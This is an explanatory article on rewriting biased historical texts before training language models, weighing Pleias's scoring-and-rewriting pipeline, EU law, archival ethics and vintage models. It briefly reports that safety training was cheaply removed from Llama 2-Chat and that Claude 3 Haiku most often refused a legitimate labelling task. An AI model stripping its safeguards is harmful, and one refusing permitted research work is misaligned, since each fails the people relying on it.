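# Rewriting historical texts to correct past bias before training AI models: ethical and practical limits

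## What is rewritten, and why

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on very large quantities of text. Some of it comes from old novels, newspapers, sermons, court reports and scientific papers that carry their writers' prejudices. Before training, developers can change the worst passages, usually by having another language model reword them. Supporters hope the resulting model will be less prejudiced, but critics expect it to be wrong about the past.

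### How a model learns from text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers gather a collection of documents, the corpus, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. Repeating this many times lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole corpus. The value of −log p is 0.7 for a token to which the model gave a probability of one half, and 6.9 for a token to which it gave one in a thousand. NVIDIA pretrained one recent model on 20 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

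This procedure does not separate facts from attitudes. The model lowers its prediction error by making common continuations in the corpus more probable, whether that means "Paris" after "the capital of France is" or an insult after "the Irish are". Later stages of training teach the model to answer questions and decline some requests, but they start from the model that pretraining produced.

There is good evidence that a model's factual knowledge depends on the texts it learns from. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a vintage model (one that learns only from text written before a chosen date) on English from 1700 to 1913. They then measured the probability it assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. The model assigned lower probabilities to events after 1913 than to earlier ones, while a modern model's probabilities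 stayed comparatively flat throughout. The evidence that attitudes also depend on the training texts is weaker. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, write that training on old texts "would lead to the reproduction and circulation of harmful language". That would follow from the mechanism, but they did not test it.

### Why old text is in demand

The main attraction of older texts is legal. Congress extended the copyright term for older American works to 95 years (Duke Law, *Center News*), so works published in 1930 became free to use in the United States on 1 January 2026. Tucker (2025), in *Lifecycle of Copyright* for the US Copyright Office, explains that anyone may copy or adapt a public domain work without permission, which includes rewriting it. In Britain and most of Europe, copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death (Loughborough University, *Public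 Domain Day 2026*), so a book can be free in one country and protected in another.

Modern text has become harder to get. Langlais and colleagues cite the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI and an estimate that websites' terms of service now restrict crawling for 45% of C4, a widely used web corpus. When Harvard and the Boston Public Library opened their collections to AI companies, Hershberger (2025), in *Libraries Digitize Works for AI Training, Public Use*, relayed a remark that public domain data is a prudent start because it is "less controversial". Libraries also benefit, because scanning is expensive and, as the Jamaica Gleaner (2025) reported, demand for training data now helps pay for digitisation that librarians already wanted to do.

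The largest open collection is Common Corpus, from the French company Pleias. It has about 2 trillion tokens, of which 886 billion are old books and newspapers; the rest is mostly government documents, science and computer code. American newspapers make up about 199 billion of the historical tokens and French newspapers about 111 billion. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes Harvard's collection of 983,004 volumes. About 60% of the wider collection they come from dates from 1820 to 1920, and nearly a third has no usable date. A newer set from the Boston Public Library covers Massachusetts newspapers from 1795 to 1930, cut into 83 million articles and other segments. *Historical newspapers dataset released* (English, 2026) puts it at over 16 billion tokens.

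| Corpus | Contents | Tokens | Size against a 20-trillion-token training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus, historical part | Books and newspapers in more than 13 languages | 886 billion | 4.4% |
| Institutional Books | Harvard Library volumes | 242 billion | 1.2% |
| TypewriterCorpus, used by Luo and colleagues | English text, 1700–1913 | 54 billion | 0.3% |
| Boston newspapers | 1.47 million scanned pages | 16 billion | 0.1% |

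These figures can't be added together, because TypewriterCorpus is almost entirely a subset of Institutional Books and token counts depend on how the text is split. Five common methods give between 248 and 311 billion tokens for the same Harvard collection. For a model the size of NVIDIA's, all the old text in Common Corpus would be a small share of the training data. Old text can make up close to half of the training data for a model whose developer uses only openly licensed data, and it makes up all of the data for a vintage model. How developers treat old text therefore matters most for these last two groups.

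### Four things called bias

Zijlma and Luthra, in *So, Everything Is Biased... Now What?!*, observe that archivists, historians and computer scientists mean different things by "bias". They break the term down into more specific problems, such as harmful language, gaps and unequal representation. Anyone who wants to rewrite old text needs a similar breakdown, because "correcting" a passage can mean four different operations. The example sentences below are invented.

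Demeaning words are the simplest case. Where a reporter wrote "The half-wit who sweeps the depot found the missing mail sack on Tuesday," a rewriter (the person or model that produces the new text) replaces "half-wit" with the neutral word "man." This keeps the event but removes the reporter's contempt, which was also a fact about the period.

A false claim about a group may contain no offensive words, as in "Women lack the powers of concentration that algebra demands." Changing the vocabulary does not correct such a claim, so the rewriter has to change what the author asserted. Deleting the claim leaves a gap in the surrounding argument, while reversing it attributes to the author an opinion that the author would have denied.

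Some historical texts leave people out. "Mr. Harlan built the mill in 1841 and ran it for thirty years." Suppose that hired men laid every stone and that Mrs. Harlan kept the accounts. Correcting the sentence means adding people rather than replacing words, and the information has to come from another document. A rewriter without that document can only make it up. Zijlma and Luthra give a real example from the archives of the Dutch East India Company. A nineteenth-century index to its wills lists about 10,000 European men but omits both the women who made wills jointly with them and the enslaved people whom the wills mention. A free Christian woman named Magdalena van Boegis appears in one of the documents, but nobody could find her through the index. Researchers filled the gap by extracting the missing people from transcripts of the wills, so every addition had a source.

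Finally, a sentence can accurately report an injustice, as in "The state medical college again refused to admit women this year." This sentence needs no correction because the injustice lies in what the college did, and softening the sentence would make the history false. Such sentences are difficult for automatic tools to judge. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) had language models score old passages for prejudice and violence, with instructions to give zero to a text that mentions such things objectively. The models remained very sensitive to any description of a violent event.

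### Six treatments of one sentence

Real passages mix these problems. For example, an invented newspaper item from 1887 reads: "Doyle, a shiftless Irishman and like all his race a drunkard, pulled two children from the river on Sunday." It contains a demeaning word, a false claim about a group and a true report of a rescue. A developer can handle it in six ways, ordered here from least to most intrusive.

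1. Leave it. The model trains on the sentence as the newspaper printed it. Harvard keeps the text of Institutional Books in its original form and puts a notice about harmful language in the documentation. A model that trains only on the text of the books never meets that notice.
2. Annotate it. "[Boston newspaper, 1887. The remark about the Irish is a prejudice of the time and is false.] Doyle, a shiftless Irishman and like all his race a drunkard, pulled two children from the river on Sunday." Every original word is still there.
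3. Filter it. The sentence, or the whole article, leaves the corpus, and the rescue disappears along with the insult. Crude filters take out a good deal more. The makers of C4 dropped every document that contained any word on a list of obscenities. Arnett and colleagues found "bitch" many times in one set of historical newspapers, and it always meant a female dog or another animal.
4. Replace single words. "Doyle, an unemployed Irishman and like all his people a drunkard, pulled two children from the river on Sunday." This is politer, but the slur on the Irish stands, and "unemployed" is a guess. Pleias already makes small substitutions of this kind in Common Corpus to protect privacy, exchanging personal details such as telephone numbers for fictitious but realistic ones.
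5. Rewrite the passage. "Doyle, an Irishman, pulled two children from the river on Sunday." The rescue survives and the prejudice is gone, as is any sign that a newspaper once printed it. Arnett and colleagues at Pleias propose this for the worst passages, with a content warning for milder ones.
6. Retell it in another form, for example as a quiz item that asks who saved two children from the river and gives the answer "Doyle". The reporter's voice has vanished completely, and so have the day and the man's nationality.

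Filtering does not fit neatly into this order, because it loses more of the original than replacing a word does but attributes nothing to the reporter that the reporter did not write. Word replacement and every treatment after it create sentences that nobody wrote in 1887.

### The record and the training copy

All six treatments leave the original newspaper unchanged. The record is the original document as an archive, library or journal keeps it. The training copy is the version a model trains on. If a library altered its scans, later readers would have nothing to check against. Rewriting a training copy is much more limited, and anyone who doubts the new version can still read the old one, provided the developer has kept a link between the two.

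A training copy of old print is never identical to the record, because the software that converts page images into text makes mistakes. In a funeral notice from 1910, older software transcribed a relative's name as "Mrs. Clifford a eyo", while the Boston Public Library's newer process produced "Mrs. Clifford Prevost". Repairs like this increase fidelity, the agreement between the training copy and the record, whereas rewriting to remove prejudice deliberately reduces it. The distinction between repair and rewriting is not always clear. Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that on badly damaged pages, their model for correcting scanning errors can act as "a synthetic rewriting tool", producing plausible text where the original is unreadable.

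Where they can, Cargnelutti and colleagues publish two versions of each book, the text as first extracted and a tidied one without stray page numbers, running heads and line-end hyphens. The tidying cut only about 1% of the characters, but they did not want the tidied version to replace the fuller text, and they leave users to compare the two and choose. Nothing technical would stop a developer from publishing rewritten passages alongside their originals in the same way.

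### Rewriting for quality is already routine

Developers already reword training text on a vast scale, but they do it to help models learn more from each page, not to correct bias. They usually call this rephrasing. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two common methods, in which a language model rewrites a web page either as clear, well-organised English in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers.

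The volumes of rephrased text are larger than any historical corpus. For an earlier model in the same family, NVIDIA rephrased web pages of fairly good quality into 2.1 trillion new tokens (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025). The company also had a model revise English Wikipedia for clarity and formatting, and removed the reference sections in the process. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text for the American company Arcee's models, made with methods that build on *BeyondWeb* (2025). That is more than seven times the size of the historical part of Common Corpus.

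Rewriting also takes little computing power. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used models to rewrite web pages as tables, lists of frequently asked questions, tutorials and maths problems. Models trained on an equal mix of these and ordinary web text averaged between 14.3 and 15.3 on twelve tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning, against 13.8 for the best unaltered web corpus they tried. For the maths problems, a small rewriter with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) produced better training data than one with 27 billion. The tests did not measure whether the rewritten pages still agreed with their sources.

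*From Data to Device* (2026), a paper on a small German model, treats rephrasing as "standard practice" and applies it to 84 billion tokens of web pages that had scored poorly for educational value. The rewriter turned them into 73 billion tokens of textbook passages, children's textbooks and blog posts. The paper says repetitive, colloquial and non-educational content probably dropped out. A model trained only on the rephrased pages did about as well on benchmarks as models trained on pages that were better to begin with. But the loss of colloquial writing could matter to historians, because it often preserves ordinary people's voices. Cost and technique no longer prevent the rewriting of old text, but benchmark gains on web pages provide very little evidence about whether a rewritten newspaper from 1887 is still a reliable source on that year.

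There are three views on what to do with such text. Some people would rewrite the worst passages in the training copy, so that the model learns about the rescue without learning the contempt. Others would leave the text as written, because they think a model needs exposure to past prejudices to describe them accurately, and that developers can manage its behaviour by other means. A third group would keep every original word but add a date, a source or a warning, to give the model a chance to learn who said such things and when.

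## The case for rewriting

Supporters of rewriting usually start from a shortage of text. Developers who train on the open web can discard every page that looks hateful and still have more text than they need, but those limited to public domain and openly licensed material have no such surplus. Arnett and colleagues, who built the only published pipeline for rewriting historical text, give this shortage as their reason for not simply filtering out the worst passages.

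Filters designed for the web make the shortage worse. The team tried an existing toxicity classifier on a sample of Common Corpus. The classifier, trained on modern web text, scores how hateful, demeaning or violent a passage is. It gave 0.99 out of 1 to a page of Deuteronomy about forbidden meat and tithes, and 0.97 to a French account of inscriptions on church bells, full of capital letters and scanning errors. A developer who deleted everything above 0.9 would lose scripture and parish history as well as hateful text.

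### Why not correct the model afterwards?

A company that serves its model from its own website can use a second model to block bad answers. If a developer publishes the model for anyone to download, users can leave out the second model and undo the safety training. Arnett and colleagues point to a 2023 experiment in which researchers cheaply removed safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat, and they conclude that safety in open models "must start with thorough data filtering". They claim that each improvement to the data lowers the probability of toxic behaviour that the model starts with, though they don't expect clean data to make a model harmless.

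The 2023 experiment supports only part of this. It shows that retraining can remove a model's refusals, but someone who can do that can also retrain the model on hateful text, however clean its pretraining data was. To find out whether a model is harder to make prejudiced if its pretraining data contained no prejudice, researchers have to train models with and without prejudiced data and compare them. The direct tests so far have used modern web pages rather than old newspapers.

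Supporters also argue that a model's prejudices would harm people alive today, whereas Doyle and the reporter who called him shiftless in the invented 1887 item are long dead. Rogers (2021), in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, lists direct psychological harm and the spread of stereotypes among the effects on minority groups, and adds that models can amplify the biases in their data. Rewording a training copy seems to do very little harm by comparison, since it leaves the record intact.

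### No corpus is neutral

Rogers argues that nobody has an untouched past to train on, in reply to the objection that developers have no business tidying it up. Every corpus is a sample of what certain people wrote, and it carries their preferences and values. Even a crawl of the whole web leaves out people with little access to technology and everything said on closed platforms. A model trained on the sample makes predictions that fit the sample's picture of the world, and people then read the model's output. Taking whatever text is easiest to get "is also a choice, an act of curation", so in her view developers can only decide how much thought to put into curation.

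The point applies strongly to old newspapers. An editor in 1887 printed what owners and subscribers would accept, libraries later kept some titles and lost others, and limited budgets meant only some of those were scanned. Men like Doyle seldom wrote the reports about themselves. Someone who trains a model on the surviving pages exactly as printed accepts all of those earlier decisions.

Rogers fully agrees with the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg that some models should reflect how people really use language. A researcher who studies prejudice, for example, should leave the racist comments in. But most developers are building products, and they may want a product that is less racist than its sources. Rogers also accepts that changing the model instead of the data may work better, and calls this an empirical question. She thinks there is no single correct answer to whose values should guide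 the selection, and she asks developers to document their choices so that users know what the data represents.

Her argument refutes the idea that leaving text alone is neutral, but it gives rewriting less support than its supporters might like. She uses "curation" to mean deciding what to include. Selection changes how often an opinion appears in the training data, whereas rewriting changes the opinion that a particular writer appears to have held. A developer could follow her advice by adding Irish, Black and women's newspapers from the same decades, without rewriting any of them.

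Talat and Lauscher (2022), in *Back to the Future*, defend altering the text itself. Borrowing the idea of historical fiction, they argue that anyone who collects data is already telling a story about the past, usually the story of dominant groups, so developers should deliberately write other stories in which marginalised people have a place. To show how, they took about 1.8 million passages from English Wikipedia and replaced "he", "she" and all related forms with the matching forms of "xe", a gender-neutral pronoun. They then continued training an existing language model, RoBERTa, on the altered text.

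Their measure compares the model's internal representations of words. Cosine similarity is higher when two representations point in more nearly the same direction, and the score is

d = average similarity of "person" to the gendered pronouns − average similarity of "person" to the forms of "xe".

In the original model, d was positive almost everywhere it was measured, meaning that "he" and "she" were closer to "person" than "xe" was. After training on the altered text, d was negative almost everywhere. A second version, which stored the change in small add-on modules, shifted less, but users can switch those modules off to restore the original model.

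So changing words in the training text changes how a model represents people, at least for one pronoun. Talat and Lauscher did not test whether the model treated non-binary people any better, or whether it was still accurate about the men and women in those articles after their pronouns were replaced with one they had never used. They also warn that someone could use the same technique to erase a group from the data.

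### How the Pleias pipeline works

Arnett and colleagues built a much more cautious pipeline. They started by drawing 2 million passages from 13 Common Corpus collections in nine languages. They took 250,000 passages each from American newspapers, American books, French newspapers and French books, and the rest from German, Italian, Spanish, Polish, Portuguese, Dutch and Latin texts.

Each passage gets a score for each of five kinds of harm: violence, and prejudice about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, or disability. A passage scores 0 if it mentions these subjects objectively, 1 if it implies a prejudice, 2 if it states one openly but without aggression, and 3 if it promotes hatred, claims a group is superior or calls for violence. Human scorers disregarded slurs and offensive words because the team wanted to catch prejudice in what a passage claims, which a list of banned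 words misses.

The team scored only 15 passages by hand, used them to refine its instructions, and compared three language models' scores with the human ones. GPT-3.5 was too lenient, while Claude 3 Haiku was too severe and the most likely to refuse the task. Llama 3.1, which anyone can download, came closest to the human scores, so the team used it to label all 2 million passages.

Fifteen passages are a weak basis for 2 million labels, and the team writes that it could not afford to have people check them. Some of the labelled passages are not old. Among the examples the paper presents as American newspaper text, one describes a terrorist whom someone "radicalized online", and another, an oath attributed to the Jesuits, ends with a language model's refusal: "I can't fulfill that request." An earlier processing step, perhaps the one that corrects scanning errors, probably introduced this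 modern text.

Llama is too slow to label a whole corpus, since it took 205 minutes on one high-end chip to label 100,000 passages. The team therefore trained a small classifier, Celadon, on about 640,000 of Llama's labels, and Celadon does the same job in 5 minutes. The main difficulty was that serious prejudice is rare. Only 325 of the training passages scored 3 for disability, while 98% scored 0, so a classifier that always gave a score of 0 would be right 98% of the time but miss every prejudiced passage. To prevent this, the team multiplied the usual training penalty, −log p for the correct score, by a weight that grows as the classifier makes more mistakes on that score.

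Adding up the five scores gives a total between 0 and 15, and the total decides what happens to the passage.

| Total score | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3, with no single score of 3 | Leave as printed |
| 3 from one category alone, or 4 to 6 | Add a content warning |
| 7 or more | Rewrite |

The sentence calling Doyle "a shiftless Irishman and like all his race a drunkard" scores 2 for race or origin because the reporter states a prejudice openly but doesn't urge anyone to act on it. The other four scores are 0, so the total is 2 and the sentence goes into the corpus exactly as the newspaper printed it. A harsher scorer might give it a 3, which would add a warning, but neither score is close to requiring a rewrite.

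An invented editorial from the same year reads: "The Irish are a lower breed, their Church is a fraud on simple minds, and honest men should burn them out of the ward." The claim of superiority scores 3 for race or origin, the remark about the Church 2 for religion, and the call to arson 3 for violence. The total is 8, so a model rewrites it. Without the remark about the Church, the total would be 6, and the editorial would stay in the corpus under a content warning even though it calls for arson. No category can contribute more than 3, so a passage must score in at least three categories to reach 7. A passage that expressed hatred of a group only for its origin and called for its murder would score at most 6 and would not be rewritten.

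Some of the team's own hand scores for newspapers are also odd. A column advising mothers to skip rope and stay slim scored 3 for gender, enough to trigger a warning. An item that endorses shooting burglars and suggests tar and feathers for a man who struck his bride scored only 1 for gender and 2 for violence, which triggers no action. Even the two rewritten passages printed in the paper had human totals of 3 and 2, so neither would have gone to the rewriter under the published thresholds.

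Arnett and colleagues are deliberately lenient. They write that "over-correction is almost as detrimental to our work as under-correction", because removing too much would destroy the historical character that makes the text valuable. They expect other developers to set different thresholds.

For a content warning, Llama writes a note in the language of the passage on why the passage might be harmful, using legal, ethical, philosophical or cultural arguments. If it finds nothing wrong, it writes that instead, and the note still stays in the corpus. For rewriting, its instructions are to "mask the problematic nature" of the passage while keeping the style, tone, content and word choice as close to the original as possible. It must change nothing else and must list its edits. It can also return the passage unchanged if it classifies Celadon's flag as a mistake. There is no similar check for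 hateful passages that Celadon fails to flag.

These instructions make sense for a passage like the one about Doyle, which still describes a rescue after the contempt is removed. The editorial, however, contains only contempt. The team reports that in such cases the model rewrites the whole text "in an anti-toxic manner". This doesn't preserve the content, because it attributes to the writer something close to the opposite of what the writer believed.

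The thresholds also weaken the argument that historical text is too scarce to delete. For every kind of harm except violence, generally fewer than 5% of passages in a collection scored above 0, and a passage needs three kinds of harm to reach 7. Passages that qualify for rewriting must therefore be rare. Scarcity is a good reason to avoid crude filters, but a filter set at 7 would leave almost as much text to train on as a rewriter with the same threshold. The benefit of rewriting is that it saves facts that appear only in a hateful passage.

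Arnett and colleagues show that a small company can sort and reword old text in nine languages at a manageable cost. They did not train a language model on the result, so they have no evidence that such a model would be less prejudiced, or that it would retain as much information about the nineteenth century as one trained on the original text.

### What European law requires

Supporters can also point to the European Union's AI Act, which requires certain developers to address bias in training data. Under the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, they must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must then take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" what they find. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently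 representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose.

Article 10 applies only to high-risk systems, which are AI products or safety components covered by certain EU product rules (Annex I of the Act) and systems for sensitive uses such as hiring and education (Annex III). The general-purpose models behind chatbots come under a separate chapter, which requires developers to document the training data, including any methods for detecting bias, but has no equivalent of the duty to correct bias. Article 10 also leaves open how far back a company must look when it builds a hiring tool on someone else's model, and whether it must check the old newspapers in that model's pretraining corpus.

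The article does not call for rewriting either. Its list of data preparation steps includes annotation, cleaning, updating and enrichment, and a developer might meet the duty by filtering or by adding texts from missing groups. For some purposes, rewriting could even count against a developer. A tool that marks history exams would be high-risk, and newspapers rewritten to soften their bias would arguably be errors in its training data.

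None of these duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Systems put on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

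The amending European law is more useful to supporters as a statement of principle. It describes detecting and correcting bias as a substantial public interest, citing biased scoring tools that keep certain groups from getting public permits or licences. It also lets developers of any AI model, high-risk or not, process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity or religion where strictly necessary to find and correct such biases. However, it doesn't oblige developers to look for these biases, and it leaves the method of correcting them to those doing the rewriting.

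### Does the change stay in the copy?

The claim that rewriting harms nobody depends on the original texts remaining unchanged. That is good enough for a historian who reads the newspapers of 1887, but much less reassuring for a student who only asks a chatbot how Boston newspapers wrote about the Irish.

Rogers's argument about selecting training data also supports rewriting it. She argues that people learn from a language model's text just as they do from a human writer's, and potentially on a far larger scale. In 2021, OpenAI's GPT-3 alone was already producing 4.5 billion words a day. People who learn history this way encounter only the version in the training data, so that version serves as their historical record.

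Supporters who argue that the wording of the training copy affects how a model treats people today must also accept that it affects how the model describes people in the past.

The Pleias thresholds keep the sneer at Doyle but not the call to burn out the ward. A model trained mostly on such text would learn that the press of the 1880s was often condescending but seldom called for violence, and the student would probably come away with too mild an idea of what Irish families had to fear.

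How much this matters depends on the rest of the training data. In a training run of 20 trillion tokens, modern histories that describe anti-Irish violence would probably outweigh a few softened editorials. The training data for a model limited to openly licensed text includes fewer modern histories, and a vintage model's includes none. Developers of these models have the most reason to rewrite, but their users would also be the most affected by the changes.

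A supporter could accept all of this and still prefer to rewrite, arguing that a model that understates the hatred of 1887 does less damage than one that repeats it. That seems right for a hiring tool but is harder to defend for a history tutor. Developers usually can't tell during pretraining which of these uses their model will have.

Better record-keeping would help. The rewriter in the Pleias pipeline already lists its edits, which the team uses to improve the rewriting. A developer could publish that list with a link to the original page so researchers could check what had changed. The student would still see only the chatbot's answer. If the student posts that answer online, it may enter the training data of a later model with no link to the newspaper.

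## The case for leaving the record as written

A historian can quote an 1887 newspaper as evidence because nobody has reworded it since. Opponents of rewriting want the text that models learn from to be left unaltered too. They borrow arguments from archivists, scholarly editors and human rights law, and cite research that only works on the original text.

### What makes a document evidence

InterPARES, a research project on preserving electronic records, defines an authentic record as one that "is what it purports to be and is free from tampering or corruption". To check this, archivists look at a document's identity (who wrote it, when, for whom and in the course of what business) and its integrity (whether anyone has altered it since). A record can be authentic even if what it says is false. If a Boston newspaper printed a lie about the Irish on the date at the top of the page, the page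 is authentic, and it is very good evidence about the newspaper even though it is poor evidence about the Irish.

The British archivist Hilary Jenkinson argued that records deserve trust because the people who made them were doing business and not thinking of later historians. This fits ledgers better than newspapers, whose editors wrote to persuade, though the people they wanted to persuade were the readers of 1887. The reporter in the invented item who called Doyle "shiftless" was not trying to document contempt for the Irish, so the word is good evidence of what a reporter could print without expecting complaints. A rewriter works with today's users in mind, so any replacement for "shiftless" is evidence about the present.

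The International Council on Archives turned these ideas into professional rules in its *Code of Ethics for Archivists* (1996). The code tells archivists to resist anyone who wants them to "conceal or distort facts", and it makes no exception for good intentions. They should keep a permanent record of their work on their holdings and tell users when they temporarily remove restricted documents from a file. They should also preserve the original relationships between documents, since a letter often makes sense only beside the one it answers.

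Developers break that last rule before any rewriting starts, when they cut documents into passages and shuffle them for pretraining. The code covers people who look after records, and a developer who rewrites a training copy doesn't change the record itself. A rewritten passage can even meet the InterPARES definition, because one labelled "reworded by Llama 3.1 from a Boston newspaper of 1887" is what it purports to be.

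If a passage from an 1887 newspaper is reworded and nothing in the text labels the change, the model learns the new wording as what the newspaper printed. The archival argument therefore rules out only rewriting that passes for the original. Most rewritten training text will pass for the original if developers put the labels in their documentation instead of in the text.

### Changing a text in the open

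Scholarly editors do alter old texts. When the surviving copy of a play contains a nonsensical line, an editor may print what the author probably wrote. The main rule of this practice, called emendation, is that a reader must be able to undo it. The edition lists each change beside the reading it replaced, usually at the foot of the page or the back of the book. An editor who thought that "Sunday" in the Doyle item was a misprint for "Saturday" would print "Saturday" and add the note "Saturday] Sunday 1887".

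Film archivists follow a similar rule when they restore a damaged print. The *Code of Ethics* that the International Federation of Film Archives used until 2025 required archives to record the "nature and rationale of any debatable decision" and show that record to any audience or researcher who wanted it. Scientific journals also normally mark a retracted paper and leave it readable.

The purpose of emendation is to recover what the author wrote or meant to write. The reporter meant "shiftless", so removing the word takes the text further from the reporter's meaning. Correcting prejudice is therefore not emendation, even if the editor lists every change. It is more like bowdlerising a classic, cutting or softening it for family reading.

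The duty to disclose changes still applies, and meeting it would take little effort. The Pleias rewriter's list of edits may be incomplete because a language model generates it, but an ordinary file-comparison program can list every difference between two versions. Publishing that list would meet the editors' standard for human readers. The model still wouldn't have access to the list unless it was part of the training text.

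### The right to know

The third argument is about justice. The United Nations principles on combating impunity, which an independent expert updated in 2005, recognise that victims, their families and whole societies have a right to know the truth about grave abuses. Under the principles, states must therefore preserve archives and prevent anyone from removing, destroying, concealing or falsifying them. The principles describe a people's knowledge of the history of its oppression as part of its heritage, and one stated reason for keeping the evidence is to guard against denial. They express a widely shared view of states' duties to victims, though they are not a treaty.

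Much of the evidence about slavery and colonial rule comes from enslavers and colonial rulers. Suppose a Caribbean newspaper carried this invented advertisement: "Ran away from Hope estate, a woman named Phibba, scarred on both shoulders by the whip, speaks English and French." The owner paid for it to get Phibba back, but it is now evidence that somebody whipped her, that she spoke two European languages and that she escaped. A rewriter that removed the scars as violent content would protect the owner by removing the evidence of the whipping.

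Under the Pleias thresholds, this advertisement would probably get a content warning at most, so that pipeline would keep it. A developer with a stricter threshold might remove it, because the models that scored passages for Arnett and colleagues remained very sensitive to any description of violence.

The right to know is a weaker argument against rewriting training copies than against altering archives, because a court or a truth commission would consult the original newspaper. But the principles also cover what a people knows about its past, and someone who wanted to play down slavery could quote a popular chatbot that had learned about it from softened newspapers. The right to know is therefore a very strong reason to keep the original record and a moderate reason not to rewrite the training copies for any model that people will ask about history.

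It also doesn't settle what Phibba would have wanted. Under their code, archivists should respect the privacy of the people records describe, especially those who "had no voice" in what became of the material. Phibba had no say in how the owner described her, and her descendants might want the advertisement kept, withheld or retold.

### Prejudice as something to measure

Some researchers study the prejudice in old texts. Havens, Terras and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty and Inclusivity in Gender Bias Annotation*, had people label gendered and gender-biased language in the catalogue descriptions of a British university's archives. They regard bias in language as inescapable, so they want researchers to identify which kinds a text contains before anyone tries to reduce them, which is impossible if the bias has already been removed.

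Other work tracks prejudice over time. In *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents*, Borenstein, Stańczak and colleagues (2023) studied eighteenth- and nineteenth-century newspapers from the colonial Caribbean. They trained models that represent each word by the words that appear near it, and tracked which words were associated with which groups of people. They found that racial and gender bias depended on each other and had distinct effects in combination. Researchers in this area typically compare a word's similarity to terms for two groups, as Talat and Lauscher's measure does, but they calculate the score separately for each period to see how usage changed.

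Rewriting would distort measurements of how prejudice changed over time, and could even reverse a trend. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of newspaper passages about the Irish were viciously hostile in the 1850s and 4% in the 1900s. If a rewriter catches 80% of them in both periods, 2% and 0.8% are left, so the decline is still visible but shrinks from 6 percentage points to 1.2. But classifiers don't work equally well on every period's language and print. If the rewriter catches 90% of the earlier passages and only half of the later ones, 1% and 2% are left, and hostility appears to have doubled.

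Researchers who measure prejudice in this way usually work from an archive's own files, so rewriting a developer's private training copy would not affect them. It would be a problem for them if the rewritten corpus became the easiest version to download, which is quite likely for a large open collection like Common Corpus. They could not avoid the problem if they wanted to measure prejudice using a language model trained on the rewritten text.

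### Models with no hindsight

Vintage models are trained only on text written before a chosen date. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth illustrate their use with the Munich Agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. A historian who studies the agreement can't forget the war that followed, and they argue that no prompt can remove that knowledge from a model trained on modern text. Researchers could use a model trained only on text from before the war to explore how people reasoned when the outcome was still open.

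Each model in the Ranke-4B family has 4 billion parameters. The developer news site daily.dev lists training cutoffs of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946 and a training set of 80 billion tokens.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a larger model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English drawn from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They want to know whether such a model can anticipate later events and inventions, and whether it can learn things that did not exist when its training texts were written. Given a few example programs in Python, talkie wrote some correct programs, all either one line long or small changes to an example.

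TypewriterLM, the 1913 model from Luo and colleagues, has 7.24 billion parameters. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) assembled 3.1 billion words of Polish text printed between 1800 and 1918 and trained three small models on them for about $104. The largest has 349 million parameters. Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, it answered 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince.

Kocur used spelling to test whether a modern model can simply be told to write like a newspaper of 1905, which might make training on unaltered period texts unnecessary. Polish printers of the period often wrote *komisya* where the modern word is *komisja*, and Kocur left the old forms in the corpus. In text from the period, 33% of such words had the modern ending, compared with 27% in the largest Wieszcz model's output. Two modern Polish models used the modern ending at least 95% of the time, and a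 heading in the old spelling that announced a newspaper of 1905 hardly changed this. Four genuine passages in the old spelling lowered this to 45% and 77%, compared with 3% for the Wieszcz model. Neither modern model was large or trained to follow instructions, so the best chatbots would surely do better.

*Chronologic* (2026) compares the chat version of talkie with a much stronger model, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, on questions from dated books, such as an 1895 engineering textbook, where answers should suit the time. Talkie scored 87.7 for fidelity to the date and Gemini 76.7, with margins of error that just overlap. On knowledge, talkie scored 22.6 and Gemini 98.2. Similarly, in a paper on language history, *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2026), models trained from scratch on period text kept to historical divisions better than existing models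 that had received extra training on it.

A vintage model, then, is probably better evidence of how people wrote and a much worse source of facts. When Luo and colleagues asked talkie's chat version about 719 events from before its own cutoff, it gave the right year and some correct detail for only 34.5%. The best version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2% of the events before 1914.

These models also show modern influences. Levine and colleagues found that talkie contained knowledge of the United Nations because some later documents had slipped past their filters. They taught it conversation partly from etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides, but they also used Anthropic's Claude to grade its answers, and they acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour in ways foreign to 1930. An earlier version answered in listicles after this training. Luo and colleagues avoided modern prose by building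 every training answer from the words of an old source, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this". Their model still contained knowledge of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which they traced to a long-running serial that the library had catalogued under its first year.

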